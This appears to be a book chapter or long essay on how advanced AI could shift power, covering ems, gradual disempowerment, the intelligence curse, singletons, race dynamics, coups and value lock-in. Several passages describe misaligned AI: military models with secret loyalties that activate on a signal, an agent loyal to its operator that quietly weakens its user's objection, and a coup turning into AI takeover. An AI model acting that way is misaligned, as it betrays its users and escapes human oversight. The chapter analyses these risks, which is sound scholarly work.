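The agents described so far work for people. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a competitive economy in which machines do nearly all the work and are also most of the customers and citizens. These machines are "ems", short for emulations, which engineers would make by scanning human brains in enough detail to run them on computers. An em would have the scanned person's memories and habits, but its owner could copy it a million times or run it at a thousand times human speed.

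Wages would fall because copying is easy. If a job pays $10 an hour and the hardware for an em (an emulated human brain) costs $2 an hour, someone can offer a copy that does the job for $9, and someone else can offer one that does it for $8. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its power supply. About 1,000 scanned people would be enough to start this competition, and copies of the 1,000 most productive would earn most of the wages. Many copies would exist only for a working day. The economy might double every few weeks. Ordinary humans couldn't compete for work but would live comfortably on the economy's margins, presumably from what they owned.

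This scenario needs several things to be true at once:

- Engineers can emulate brains cheaply but don't understand them well enough to redesign them much.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.
- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated.
- Governments don't jointly limit copying.

Hanson's assumption about other AI has held up worst. He wrote before large language models existed. These models now write most of Anthropic's code, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI can do most work before brain emulation is possible, people may never need ems. His reasoning about wages would still apply to any worker that people can copy cheaply, much as AI sets a ceiling on wages for the laundry owner's bookkeeping.

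The economist Bryan Caplan also objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson often predicts ems will do something because humans typically do it, even though employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan expects employers to pick humble workaholics with little personal life, and thinks most of Hanson's details would then be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson does expect ems to be unusually hard-working, so the two disagree about how far the selection would go. Hanson also predicts that the economy would double every month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. In another Econlib post, Caplan called this an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. Hanson bases his estimate on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves and on how growth sped up from foraging to farming to industry, a trend with only three points.

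### An ecology of superintelligences

Ems would at least think like people. A stranger possibility is a world of many independent superintelligences with different abilities and aims and no single controller. Some might work for companies or governments, and others for nobody. The third stage of renting a flat would then be a small part of an economy that these machines ran mainly to deal with one another.

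A world of many superintelligences could last only if none got far enough ahead to stop the rest. In the growth equation, b would have to stay at or below 1, or those behind would have to keep copying the leader. Ecologists have a similar puzzle about plankton, because many species live together on the same few nutrients even though a simple theory predicts that the best competitor should drive out the others. One explanation is that conditions keep changing before any species can win. New chips, methods and materials might likewise prevent any one superintelligence from winning.

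The superintelligences would also have to stay independent. The easy bargaining that lets two neighbours share a parking space would help them merge, or divide the world's chips and power stations among themselves. If they could trust one another to keep such an agreement, they could together behave like a singleton.

Even a lasting balance wouldn't necessarily protect people. Rivalry among the machines would help us if some of them cared about us, needed something we had, or gained an advantage over the others by keeping us on their side. Property law might also help. If the laundry owner's shop were in the same register as the machines' own buildings, the machines would have some reason to respect her title, because a register that anyone could ignore would protect none of them. But they could also agree on a new register that left people out, and negotiating one would take them very little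 effort.

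## Whether people would keep their influence

The laundry owner has some influence today because the city needs the taxes she pays and the hospital needs somebody to wash its sheets. If machines could do the washing and produce most of what the city taxes, both could treat her worse without losing much, and she would have lost her influence without anyone deciding to take it away.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to nearly everyone. Most earlier writers on the dangers of AI worried about a machine that suddenly seizes control. In this argument no machine has to want control:

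1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. AI can increasingly supply that work and thought, and a company or government that replaces people with it gains an advantage over those that don't.
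4. As these systems need people less, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
5. The systems drift towards whatever else they reward, such as growth for its own sake.
6. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others.

By the end people could have lost their influence for good, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe.

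Most people's economic influence comes from their wages. A baker bakes what the neighbours like because they have money to spend. If most income went to the owners of machines, companies would mostly produce what those owners wanted, or what other companies needed to build more machines.

A song or a political slogan used to spread only if people liked it enough to pass it on, which filtered out at least some of what was bad for them. In a post-human infosphere, machines would write most messages and select which ones to pass on. Ideas could then spread because they helped meet a company's target, such as keeping a lonely man talking to a companion app for another hour.

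A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep many people on his side. AI that did these jobs exactly as instructed would remove that check. Companies that no longer employed anyone could also campaign against taxes on machines, perhaps successfully if voters got their news from the same companies' AI.

A lot depends on the second step. If governments look after people mainly because voters make them, it might not matter much if people lose their economic usefulness. A few governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals instead of from their people's work, which provides some evidence on this.

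### Countries that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. In their account, powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the actors' hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI replaced labour, the financial reason would disappear, and states and companies would stop investing in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

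Governments build schools for several reasons, but the financial one would weaken if AI reduced how much schooling raises earnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that twelve years of school cost the state $120,000 per child and raise that person's earnings by $20,000 a year for forty years. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $240,000, twice what it spent. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $2,000 a year, the state gets back only $24,000.

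The name comes from the "resource curse". Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. One explanation is that a government that gets its money from natural resources has little reason to make its people productive. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway, by contrast, has an oil fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

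Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil for people's influence. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, and somebody has to work on the rigs and guard them. AI has no such limit, and it could eventually do the guarding. On the other hand, unlike the owner of an oil field, an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals.

Drago and Laine propose watching for the moment when governments' revenues start to look like those of resource states, but their own figures suggest that dependence on a resource doesn't settle how a state treats its people. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from minerals. A reader who replied to *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove anything. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905,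 with a competent and mostly honest civil service, before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that few countries could copy Norway. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already quite democratic did not.

Norway has also always needed its people's work. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and it needs people to run its hospitals and its army. Its history shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not what a democracy would do if most of its people's work were worth almost nothing.

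Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both then had the same autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources in the period from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. (The match isn't perfect, because Equatorial Guinea produced almost no oil before the 1990s.)

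In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue that such differences arise largely because threats to the regime frighten the rulers of oil states into sharing the money. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, when its rulers faced a rebellion and used welfare to win people over. They then tested the explanation statistically on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would carry over to AI. A government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt, because it could spot one early and put it down. If they are right, people in a dictatorship would have very little left to bargain with, and people in a democracy would have to rely mainly on their votes.

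### What a loyal AI could do for its owner

With universal basic intelligence, people would also have capable agents on their side. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine want this as part of the cure, along with better defences against catastrophes and more democratic institutions. In the short run, they would build AI that makes people more productive, so that companies still need them. In the long run, when most people could no longer compete, Drago and Laine expect them to delegate, own things and decide which goals are worth pursuing. Each person would do this through AI aligned with them individually, rather than with a company's preferences or some average of human values.

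*Guardian Angel*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, describes an AI that learns to work as its owner would, only better. The owner becomes something like the head of a company with an AI staff, and the AI screens her messages for fraud and propaganda. The essay presents this as one layer in a society's defences and says it can't solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

A loyal agent could also help people act together. Suppose the city council publishes a 600-page proposal to raise water charges for small businesses. The laundry owner would normally find out when the bill came. Her agent could read the proposal the evening it was published, calculate that it would cost her $1,900 a year, and ask other businesses' agents whether their owners objected too. Within a week, 300 owners might have a lawyer and a counter-proposal. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among the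 possible remedies because these delegates could represent people faithfully and still keep up with a much faster economy.

Organising people only multiplies the leverage they already have. A local council would listen to 300 businesses that paid taxes and did the hospital's laundry. If those businesses paid almost no tax and nobody would miss their services, even a perfectly organised strike would achieve nothing, and they would have to threaten to vote the council out.

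The agent may also serve someone other than its user. *The Frictionless Double*, on LessWrong, points out that a system can be aligned to its operator and misaligned with its user. Suppose the company that supplies the laundry owner's AI is behind the new charges, because it wants cheaper water for its data centres. The AI might still write her objection, but make it dull, or contact 30 businesses instead of 300.

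### How loyal agents could still lose

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi, treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI to its users, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how this could happen, with people handing over more decisions as AI gets smarter, until it seems illogical to make their own and get worse results.

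If the laundry owner's agent makes the right choice 95 times in 100 and she makes it 80 times, then on average she loses by taking a decision back. She could do better than the agent by overruling it only when it was wrong, but she would have to recognise those five cases.

Other people's agents add to the pressure, even when every agent is loyal to its owner. Suppose the laundry owner's agent finds a good flat for her mother at midnight and waits until breakfast for permission to sign. Another family has told its agent to sign at once, so her mother loses the flat. After this has happened twice, the laundry owner will probably let her agent sign without asking, and so will everyone else.

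Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) takes the same logic much further. He imagined minds running on computers and competing freely for a very long time. Some would spend part of their resources on things we value for their own sake, like friendship and play, and others would drop whatever didn't help them compete. In one of his scenarios, minds replace their own faculties one by one with better ones from specialist suppliers, until perhaps nobody is left who experiences anything, though the economy could still be full of complex and intelligent activity. Bostrom didn't claim this was likely.

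How quickly competition would reduce people's influence depends on growth rates. Suppose that agents serving people control 99% of all capital and spend some of the returns on their owners, so their capital grows 8% a year. Agents that ignore people control the other 1% and reinvest everything, so their capital grows 10% a year. They would control half of all capital after about 250 years. If the growth rates were 80% and 100%, it would take about 44 years.

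A shrinking share would not necessarily make people poor, because in both cases the capital that serves them keeps growing, at 8% or 80% a year. But people would suffer if the other agents used their growing share to outbid them for land and electricity, or to get the law changed. A government could change who wins, for instance by taxing capital that serves nobody, but that capital might move to a country without the tax. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from eliminating what we care about.

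### What studies have found so far

Researchers have begun to measure whether people who use AI lose skills, rely on it too heavily or let it change their minds. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop is worrying because these doctors were experienced. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

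Two randomised experiments tested how AI affects learning. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam marks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%.

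The Turkish result suggests that a guaranteed AI could protect people's skills if its designers wanted it to, although many users would rather just be given the answer. Some lost skills don't matter, and the laundry owner may be glad to forget how to do her accounts. It would be worse if she could no longer judge whether her agent was serving her interests, and none of these studies measured that ability.

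In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a company that trained its AI to please people could make the problem worse. Transcripts can't show what users did afterwards, so most of these cases are only signs of possible harm.

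*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and the right instructions up to 27%, while tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. But participants had agreed to talk to an AI that argued for one side, and they had no AI of their own to point out its mistakes.

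All of these experiments and comparisons lasted months at most. Gradual disempowerment would probably take years or decades, and it depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on individual users. The studies support the idea that people sometimes rely on AI in ways that later leave them worse off, but we can't learn from them whether institutions would stop serving people as a result.

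### Whether votes and property would be enough

Retired people mostly no longer produce anything for sale, but they own a great deal, vote in large numbers and receive pensions. If the laundry owner had a share in the machines and kept her vote, she might live like a comfortable pensioner.

This comparison assumes the rules would still hold when everybody was retired. Pensioners today depend on judges and tax officials who expect to grow old themselves. If machines did these jobs, pensioners' rights would be safe only as long as the machines followed the law when a president or a powerful company told them not to. Their property could also lose its value without anyone stealing it. A company whose shares they owned might issue new shares to its managers, or move its profitable work to another firm in which the pensioners had no stake.

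Rivalry between countries could weaken people's votes. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. Even if elections stayed free and fair, every serious party might then promise similarly low taxes on AI.

For these reasons *The Intelligence Curse* doesn't rely on institutions alone. Drago and Laine also want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible, which would give voters time to notice what was happening and demand better laws. In 2025 they extrapolated METR's measurements and concluded that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. That now looks slow. METR had found that the length of task AI could manage doubled about every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the figure since 2024 at about three months. At that rate, AI would need about three years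 instead of seven.

### Whether people could hand over safely, or stop

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent and that aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better, so not handing over control could be a grave mistake. Delegating can also increase a person's control, as someone who hires a good lawyer usually gains control over her case. The essay's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about one-tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

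But this reply assumes that people could still dismiss their AI, as a client can dismiss a lawyer. It also assumes that if AI serves individuals well, society will serve them well too. The agents that signed for flats at midnight did what each owner wanted, but together they left every owner with less say than before. AI aligned with a company or an army would serve that organisation, which may have treated people decently only because people staffed it. The reply would be much stronger if personal agents helped their owners agree on common rules, for example that no lease is binding until a person has had a day to read it.

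People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in their scenario only makes things worse, whereas people have often changed the course of a technology by organising against it or refusing to use it. Jedlička thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth, but a revolt could fail and leave people with less influence than before.

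People could also keep some decisions for themselves, in some cases with little competitive disadvantage. If a country lets only human judges evict tenants, evictions may take a week longer, but the country won't fall behind its rivals. Keeping human generals would be a much greater disadvantage if the enemy's AI reacted in seconds, and so would keeping human managers in an industry with foreign competitors. In those cases, people would need their rivals to accept the same limits.

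They would also have to choose while they still had enough votes, money and skill to enforce the choice. They would then have to think through each decision, which a judge who approves 400 evictions a day on an AI's recommendation isn't really doing.

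## How spread-out and concentrated futures compare

A country could more easily keep human generals, instead of replacing them with AI, if its rivals had to do the same. A single power above all countries could enforce that, and it could also stop arms races and hold back dangerous models. But nobody could make that power keep its promises, and if it went wrong, people would have nowhere else to move.

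### Five futures

In one possible future, a single company or state has AI far stronger than anyone else's. The leader might sell the laundry owner an older model and use the newest only for its own research, investments and, if it is a state, weapons. She could have excellent legal advice and still have no say in what the leader did.

The leading countries could put their chips and researchers into one international project and forbid anyone else to train frontier models. A citizen whose government had a seat on the board would have about as much influence over the project as she now has over the World Bank.

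An AI could also be the singleton. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes one version, the "benevolent dictator", in which a superintelligence openly runs the world and enforces strict rules, and most people are content with it. It divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. People can move between the sectors, but they can't replace the AI that designed them.

OpenAI's plan of June 2026 amounts to a few companies training and running the best models while everyone has a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and want people to build protections around AI, as they did for cars with seat belts, traffic laws and driving licences. Unlike a car, which its driver can own, a personal AGI would probably stay in a company's data centre.

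Under wide ownership and control, households, cities, cooperatives and many countries would own the chips and run models they chose. The laundry owner might have a share in a regional data centre and vote for its board. Tegmark's "egalitarian utopia" is a similar but more radical future, in which people have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. It contains no superintelligence, so it might last only until somebody built one.

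Which of these futures are realistic depends on how powerful AI becomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups, though many experts hedge between them. The "dominance doctrine" is that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI could easily overcome everyone else's defences. The "extinction doctrine" is that people will lose control of superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work without letting anyone dominate the world militarily. Someone who accepts this last doctrine can largely ignore the two kinds of singleton and focus on who owns the machines.

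### The case for one power at the top

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers create for one another. Two rival states might both prefer to test a new model for another year, but each might release it now for fear that the other won't wait. A singleton could wait because it has no rivals. It could also restrict a dangerous model to a few thousand vetted users, whereas in a divided world the most careless country could release it to everyone.

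Conflicts between independent powers could also become harder to manage if technological progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course. A world with only one army wouldn't have this kind of crisis, although it could still have a civil war.

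But having fewer decision-makers isn't always safer. Suppose each independent power has a 10% chance of making a terrible mistake this century, and one power's mistake doesn't affect the chance of another's.

| Number of powers | Chance that at least one makes the mistake | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

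A single power that releases a deadly engineered virus can ruin everybody, so for that kind of mistake the middle column matters and a singleton looks best. If a power instead adopts a cruel legal code, the others can keep their own laws, shelter people who flee, and perhaps show the offender that an alternative works. In that case the last column matters, and ten powers look far better than one.

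The 10% figure is invented. If all ten governments relied on the same AI, its blind spots could move the last column back towards 10%.

### The race to become that power

A singleton's advantages would matter little if the attempt to create one started a world war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. The argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption but ask what would follow if both were true.

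China would then have good reason to sabotage the American project, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and even a limited attack could start a war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, so the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
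- China thinks it might win. But then the race is so close that neither side can spare much time for safety.

Better security wouldn't necessarily help, because keeping Chinese spies from stealing the model would protect the American lead but give China more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race, in which the runners-up regularly went to war.

They also argue that only a very sudden leap in capability would give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere in time. A sudden leap would also leave engineers the least time to work out how to control the system, so the winner would be most likely to lose control in the scenario where winning is worth the most.

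#### Whether restraint is rational

It's common to describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one of them races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability q should hold back itself if

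10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even a very suspicious government should hold back.

However, the result depends heavily on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If a government fears permanent subjugation, and we therefore lower that payoff from 0 to −50, q has to be above 86%. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such fears could lead a country to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but that if it doesn't build one, there's a 20% chance that China will. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

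Inspections could give each side more confidence in the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That distinction seems doubtful in a world with universal basic intelligence. The same data centres could run everyone's AI during the day and train a frontier model at night, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

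### Seizing power from inside

Even if the United States won the race and kept control of its AI, Americans might not stay free. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their country. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of those few, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services.

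*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such people might take over. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. An engineer could build a secret loyalty into a military model, which would behave normally until it received a certain signal. Or a small group could have sole access to the best models for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

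AI would help plotters partly because they would need fewer people. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it. If the plot needs a thousand people, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. The figures are invented, and a real plotter would also need AI that could do the work of the other 990.

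One defence is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Outside auditors could also search models for secret loyalties, and an army could buy its AI from several developers so that a single corrupted model couldn't command the whole force. These checks would probably get little attention in a secret race.

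A coup could also turn into a takeover by the AI. The plotters would have to trust it to run the army and the police, and very few people would be left who could check what it was doing.

Universal basic intelligence by itself would do little to stop any of this. Even a million AI assistants capable of everyday tasks, such as reading leases, could not stop a general whose AI controls the drones. They might help people organise or notice suspicious orders, but stopping the plotters would also require someone outside their group to have AI nearly as strong as theirs.

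### When a mistake can't be undone

Past dictatorships eventually changed, if only because the dictator died. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit and others on how long a regime lasts. MacAskill borrows a definition of "lock-in" from Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if people were quite uncertain about its long-run future before then and have much less reason to be uncertain afterwards.

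A single dominant power that wanted to lock in a constitution could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put this AGI in charge of the country, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or rebellion can destroy them all.
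4. Restart the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

If an AGI enforced a constitution according to its drafters' intent, it would be as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. That could be a disaster if the drafters were wrong. Suppose a constitution written in 2040 defines a person as a living human body, and scientists later find that some digital minds can suffer. Human judges might gradually reinterpret the definition, but the AGI would go on enforcing what the drafters meant in 2040.

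MacAskill describes several other ways to make values last. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the police with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens' preferences wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would never want to rebel. People might also lock in their own values. A religious zealot, for example, might edit his mind so that no evidence could make him doubt.

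Lock-in could happen without a singleton. Each country could bring it about within its own borders, and two countries could build AI to enforce a treaty between them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if people settled other star systems, and these were much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Owners could still trade star systems or give them away, but anyone who started with none would have little to offer in exchange.

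MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate for which nobody could have much data, and it assumes that AGI is reasonably likely in our lifetimes. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time wouldn't last forever, because it would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. People could still have to live under that power for millions of years before then.

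#### Whether a ruler would work out what is good

Lock-in would matter less if whoever ended up in charge had or later developed good values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reports that a surprising number of its early readers thought a global dictator would have a good chance of developing them. They thought that, with superintelligent advisers, he would learn what makes a future valuable, come to want it and bring it about.

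MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and a dictator could choose AI advisers the same way. He might also prefer not to follow ethical arguments to their conclusions. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after a thousand years of ethical reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he will probably still buy it.

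People with more money than they could ever spend aren't reliably generous either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. A dictator who controlled a thousand galaxies might likewise use them to build more monuments to himself.

### What many powers can offer

With several independent powers, people can compare the results of different policies. If one country gave its citizens a monthly allowance of tokens and another gave them shares in data centres, after ten years everyone could see which policy had done more for people like the laundry owner. A singleton could run the same trial, but it would have to choose to do so and to publish the result.

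In a spread-out future, people could also leave. The residents of Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship can move between sectors, but one ruler controls them all and could close the borders at any time. People can only escape a ruler if there is a country outside its control that will let them in. Countries might be less willing to do so if they didn't need the newcomers' work.

#### Trade between people with different values

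Independent groups can also trade over what they consider good, a practice called moral trade. In an example from Forethought, one person agrees to recycle if another agrees to stop littering, and both think the world has improved.

The gains from trade could be very large if the groups want different things. Imagine that people can reach 1,000 galaxies. A majority with 90% of the power wants a pleasant, familiar life in the Milky Way and doesn't care about the other galaxies. A minority with 10% wants as many happy beings as possible and doesn't care where they live. If each group receives its share of every galaxy, the majority gets 90% of what it wants and the minority gets 10%. If the minority instead trades its part of the Milky Way for the majority's part of the other 999 galaxies, the majority gets everything it wants and the minority gets 99.9%.

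Minorities could also use trade to protect others. Most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, but if treating these minds well cost very little, the few who did care could pay everyone else to do it. AI agents would make such deals easier to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody could break.

There is reason to worry about concentrated power even if the people who hold it are no worse than anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that at least one person in a million will arrive at the right moral view and act on it. At that rate, there would be 8,000 such people among eight billion. If a hundred people chosen at random held all the power, the chance that the group included even one such person would be about 0.01%. People who seize power aren't a random sample, but they are probably no more likely than others to hold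 the right view.

### Why plurality might not be enough

Trade doesn't help much if both groups want every galaxy for themselves. If the majority in the example also wanted to fill all 1,000 galaxies with its own favourite kind of life, the minority would have nothing to offer and would be left with 10%. Sometimes one project can satisfy both sides. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But Forethought points out that people with very similar values can find compromise harder than people with very different ones. Two groups that each want the universe to worship a different god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

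As people grow richer, more of them might come to want every galaxy. Someone who now wants only a comfortable life would be satisfied with a tiny part of the universe, so a deal made today might leave nearly all the rest to others. Once he has every comfort, he may start wanting galaxies for their own sake.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose that Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice could threaten to torture millions of animals unless Bob gave her most of what he owned. Whether or not he gave in, Bob would be worse off than if Alice had never existed. Technology for unbreakable contracts might make such threats more believable. On moral views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, even a few threats that people carried out could cancel most of the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied this problem in depth and that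 very little public writing on it exists, partly because describing threats could encourage them.

Voting doesn't resolve disagreement either, because a majority could ban something it mildly disliked even if a minority valued it above everything else. Without any common rules, competition might determine the future before anyone could vote on it or trade over it.

For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think survival and a wide distribution of power would make an excellent future likely. In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that if civilisation survives, the future will on average be less than 1% as good as it could be. He now estimates 5% to 10%, largely because of arguments about trade and compromise. The figures depend on the essays' assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. Someone who thinks many futures would be nearly ideal should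 be much more optimistic about a wide distribution of power.

According to *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill's earlier answer to uncontrolled competition was a central power strong enough to pause change for a while and limit competition between values. The post objects to such a power. It would certainly be risky, since whoever controlled it could make the pause permanent. But without any common authority, it's hard to see who would stop one party from threatening another.

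### Mixed designs

Some proposals try to get the coordination without the ruler.

#### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting one or more companies develop AGI under a government's safety rules, while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Bostrom considers this imperfect but more practical than a new Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN, especially if AGI is close, because it relies mainly on existing company law and stock markets. It might also reduce the risk of sabotage, because a foreign government that owned 5% of an AGI company would lose money and its share of any future profits by bombing the company's data centres.

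The plan's weakness is that it would sell shares, so they would go to people who can afford them. If a company worth $8 trillion belonged equally to everyone on Earth, each person would have about $1,000 in shares, but a tenant who is behind on her rent isn't going to buy any. Governments could combine the plan with universal basic capital by buying shares for everybody. Even then, a billion small shareholders might have little control over the company, and the government of the country where it was based could still seize it.

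#### A body that can only stop things

Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development. Such an organisation would be less dangerous if it could halt a training run but had no frontier model of its own. It could still do harm by blocking valuable research or by holding back one member to benefit another, but seizing power would be much harder for it than for a joint project that owned the world's strongest AI.

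A lot would depend on the body's voting rules. Suppose it has ten members and each has a 10% chance of seeing a danger where there is none. If any one of them can order a halt, the chance of an unnecessary halt is 65%, as in the table of mistakes above. If a halt requires six votes, the chance drops to about 0.015%, but six governments might take too long to agree about a real danger. The body could let any member order a halt for a week and require six votes to extend it.

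Such a body would also have to enforce its decisions on its strongest members, and if it could do so reliably, it would have one of the main powers of a singleton. It would be safer if its inspectors came from rival countries and its authority expired unless members renewed it. Similarly, MacAskill notes that AI-enforced treaties needn't be permanent. Two countries could bind their armies' AI for twenty years and then decide again.

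#### Tiers that include the watchdogs

Companies already restrict some of their models' most dangerous abilities to vetted customers, which reduces misuse but gives a few people exclusive access. A country could address both problems by giving the strongest models to the institutions that are supposed to hold the government and the companies accountable, such as courts, opposition parties, auditors and other countries' regulators. Public rules would set out who qualifies and how to appeal. This might add a few thousand users, compared with billions if everyone had access.

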